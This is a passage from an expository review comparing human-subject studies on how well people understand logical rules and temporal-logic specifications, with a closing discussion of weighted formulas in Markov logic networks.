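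This matters for models that experts are supposed to correct, because an expert who can read a formula may still write a wrong one. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgments about sequences of events, they also found signs of the bias from their own experiment. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in every case except one, where the events violated the formula.

### Why the results differ

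After reading learned rules, Muggleton's students got 75 percent of the questions right if they had first tried to find the rules themselves and 62 percent if they had not. Siu's participants got 45 percent right. Length does not explain the gap. The four rules in the chemistry experiment contain 36 predicate symbols and variables. The specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and the longer ones were not significantly harder. Length may still matter for realistic models, since Siu told MIT News that the specifications were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

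Training explains part of the difference. All of Muggleton's students knew Prolog, while 49 of Siu's 62 participants had little or no familiarity with formal methods. But the experts in Siu's experiment also made many mistakes, and familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect in the follow-up by Hurley and colleagues.

How hard a logical model is to understand depends on the question a reader has to answer. Deciding whether Jake is Harry's grandparent requires finding one person who links them, while deciding whether a specification is safe requires ruling out every losing plan. A formula about friends and smoking poses both kinds of problem. Readers can easily see that it fails for one pair of people, but seeing what it implies for everyone is much harder, even though general statements are supposed to make this possible.

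The studies also measured different things. Muggleton and colleagues measured improvement, and their students started from a very low score. Siu and colleagues measured accuracy and had no group that judged the robots without a specification. Their participants might have done even worse with only examples of the robots' behaviour, in which case the formulas would have helped despite the low scores. But a large improvement can still leave people far less accurate than a safety check requires.

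Familiar names helped students with the family programs, where what they knew about fathers and mothers agreed exactly with the rules. In Vinter's experiments, familiar names misled people, whose knowledge of the world could differ from what the specification stated. A predicate such as Friends could mislead readers in the same way.

The evidence on presentation is also mixed. Siu and colleagues found that it had no effect, but Muggleton and colleagues cite two experiments on classification rules in which it did. In one, by Johan Huysmans and others, people were faster and more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In the other, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared decision lists, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does, with decision sets, in which each rule applies independently. People who saw decision sets answered questions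 faster and more accurately, and were three times as accurate when describing a class in their own words. This supports the idea that formulas are easier to understand if people can read them in isolation, although these rules had no relations or weights.

Logically equivalent formulas may also differ in how easy they are to read. Software compiles propositional theories into forms that developers chose because computers can process them quickly, but these forms may not suit people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) compared them as explanations of decisions in highway driving, emergency triage and a simple game.

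### From exact rules to weighted formulas

The rules in all these experiments either hold or fail, with no weights or probabilities. The Yelp study used a Markov logic network but collected only opinions, so the results for exact rules apply to weighted formulas only by analogy.

Some of the difficulties people have with exact formulas should carry over to weighted ones, which still have quantifiers and an if-part. Readers also have to interpret each weight and combine it with the others. In the university model, someone who understood the first two formulas perfectly would still wrongly conclude that a person outside the three other faculty types is almost certainly a professor.

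How hard it is to work out a model's prediction depends on what the reader already knows. If the model contains only the smoking formula and the reader knows which of Bob's friends smoke, the reader can calculate the log-odds that Bob smokes with one subtraction and one multiplication. This may well take less effort than working through examples. If nobody has recorded the friendships, the reader would have to add up the scores of an enormous number of possible worlds. By the reasoning behind the cognitive window, the formula could help people in the first case but not in the second.

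An experiment with weighted formulas would also have to test separately whether people can predict the model's answers and whether they can predict the facts. When the rules are exact and correct, a person who understands the learned definition of "grandparent" can do both. With a probabilistic model, a person may be able to do only one. If the model gives Bob a 77 percent chance of smoking, a reader who also says 77 percent has understood the model, whether or not Bob smokes. But if the true frequency among people like Bob is 50 percent, that reader's predictions about people will be worse than those of someone who ignored the model. Michie's criterion concerns predictions about the world, so a perfectly understood model can fail it by being wrong. To test understanding, the experimenter would have to compare people's answers with the model's own probabilities, including those after new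 evidence. Testing whether the formulas help people would require comparing the answers with what actually happened.
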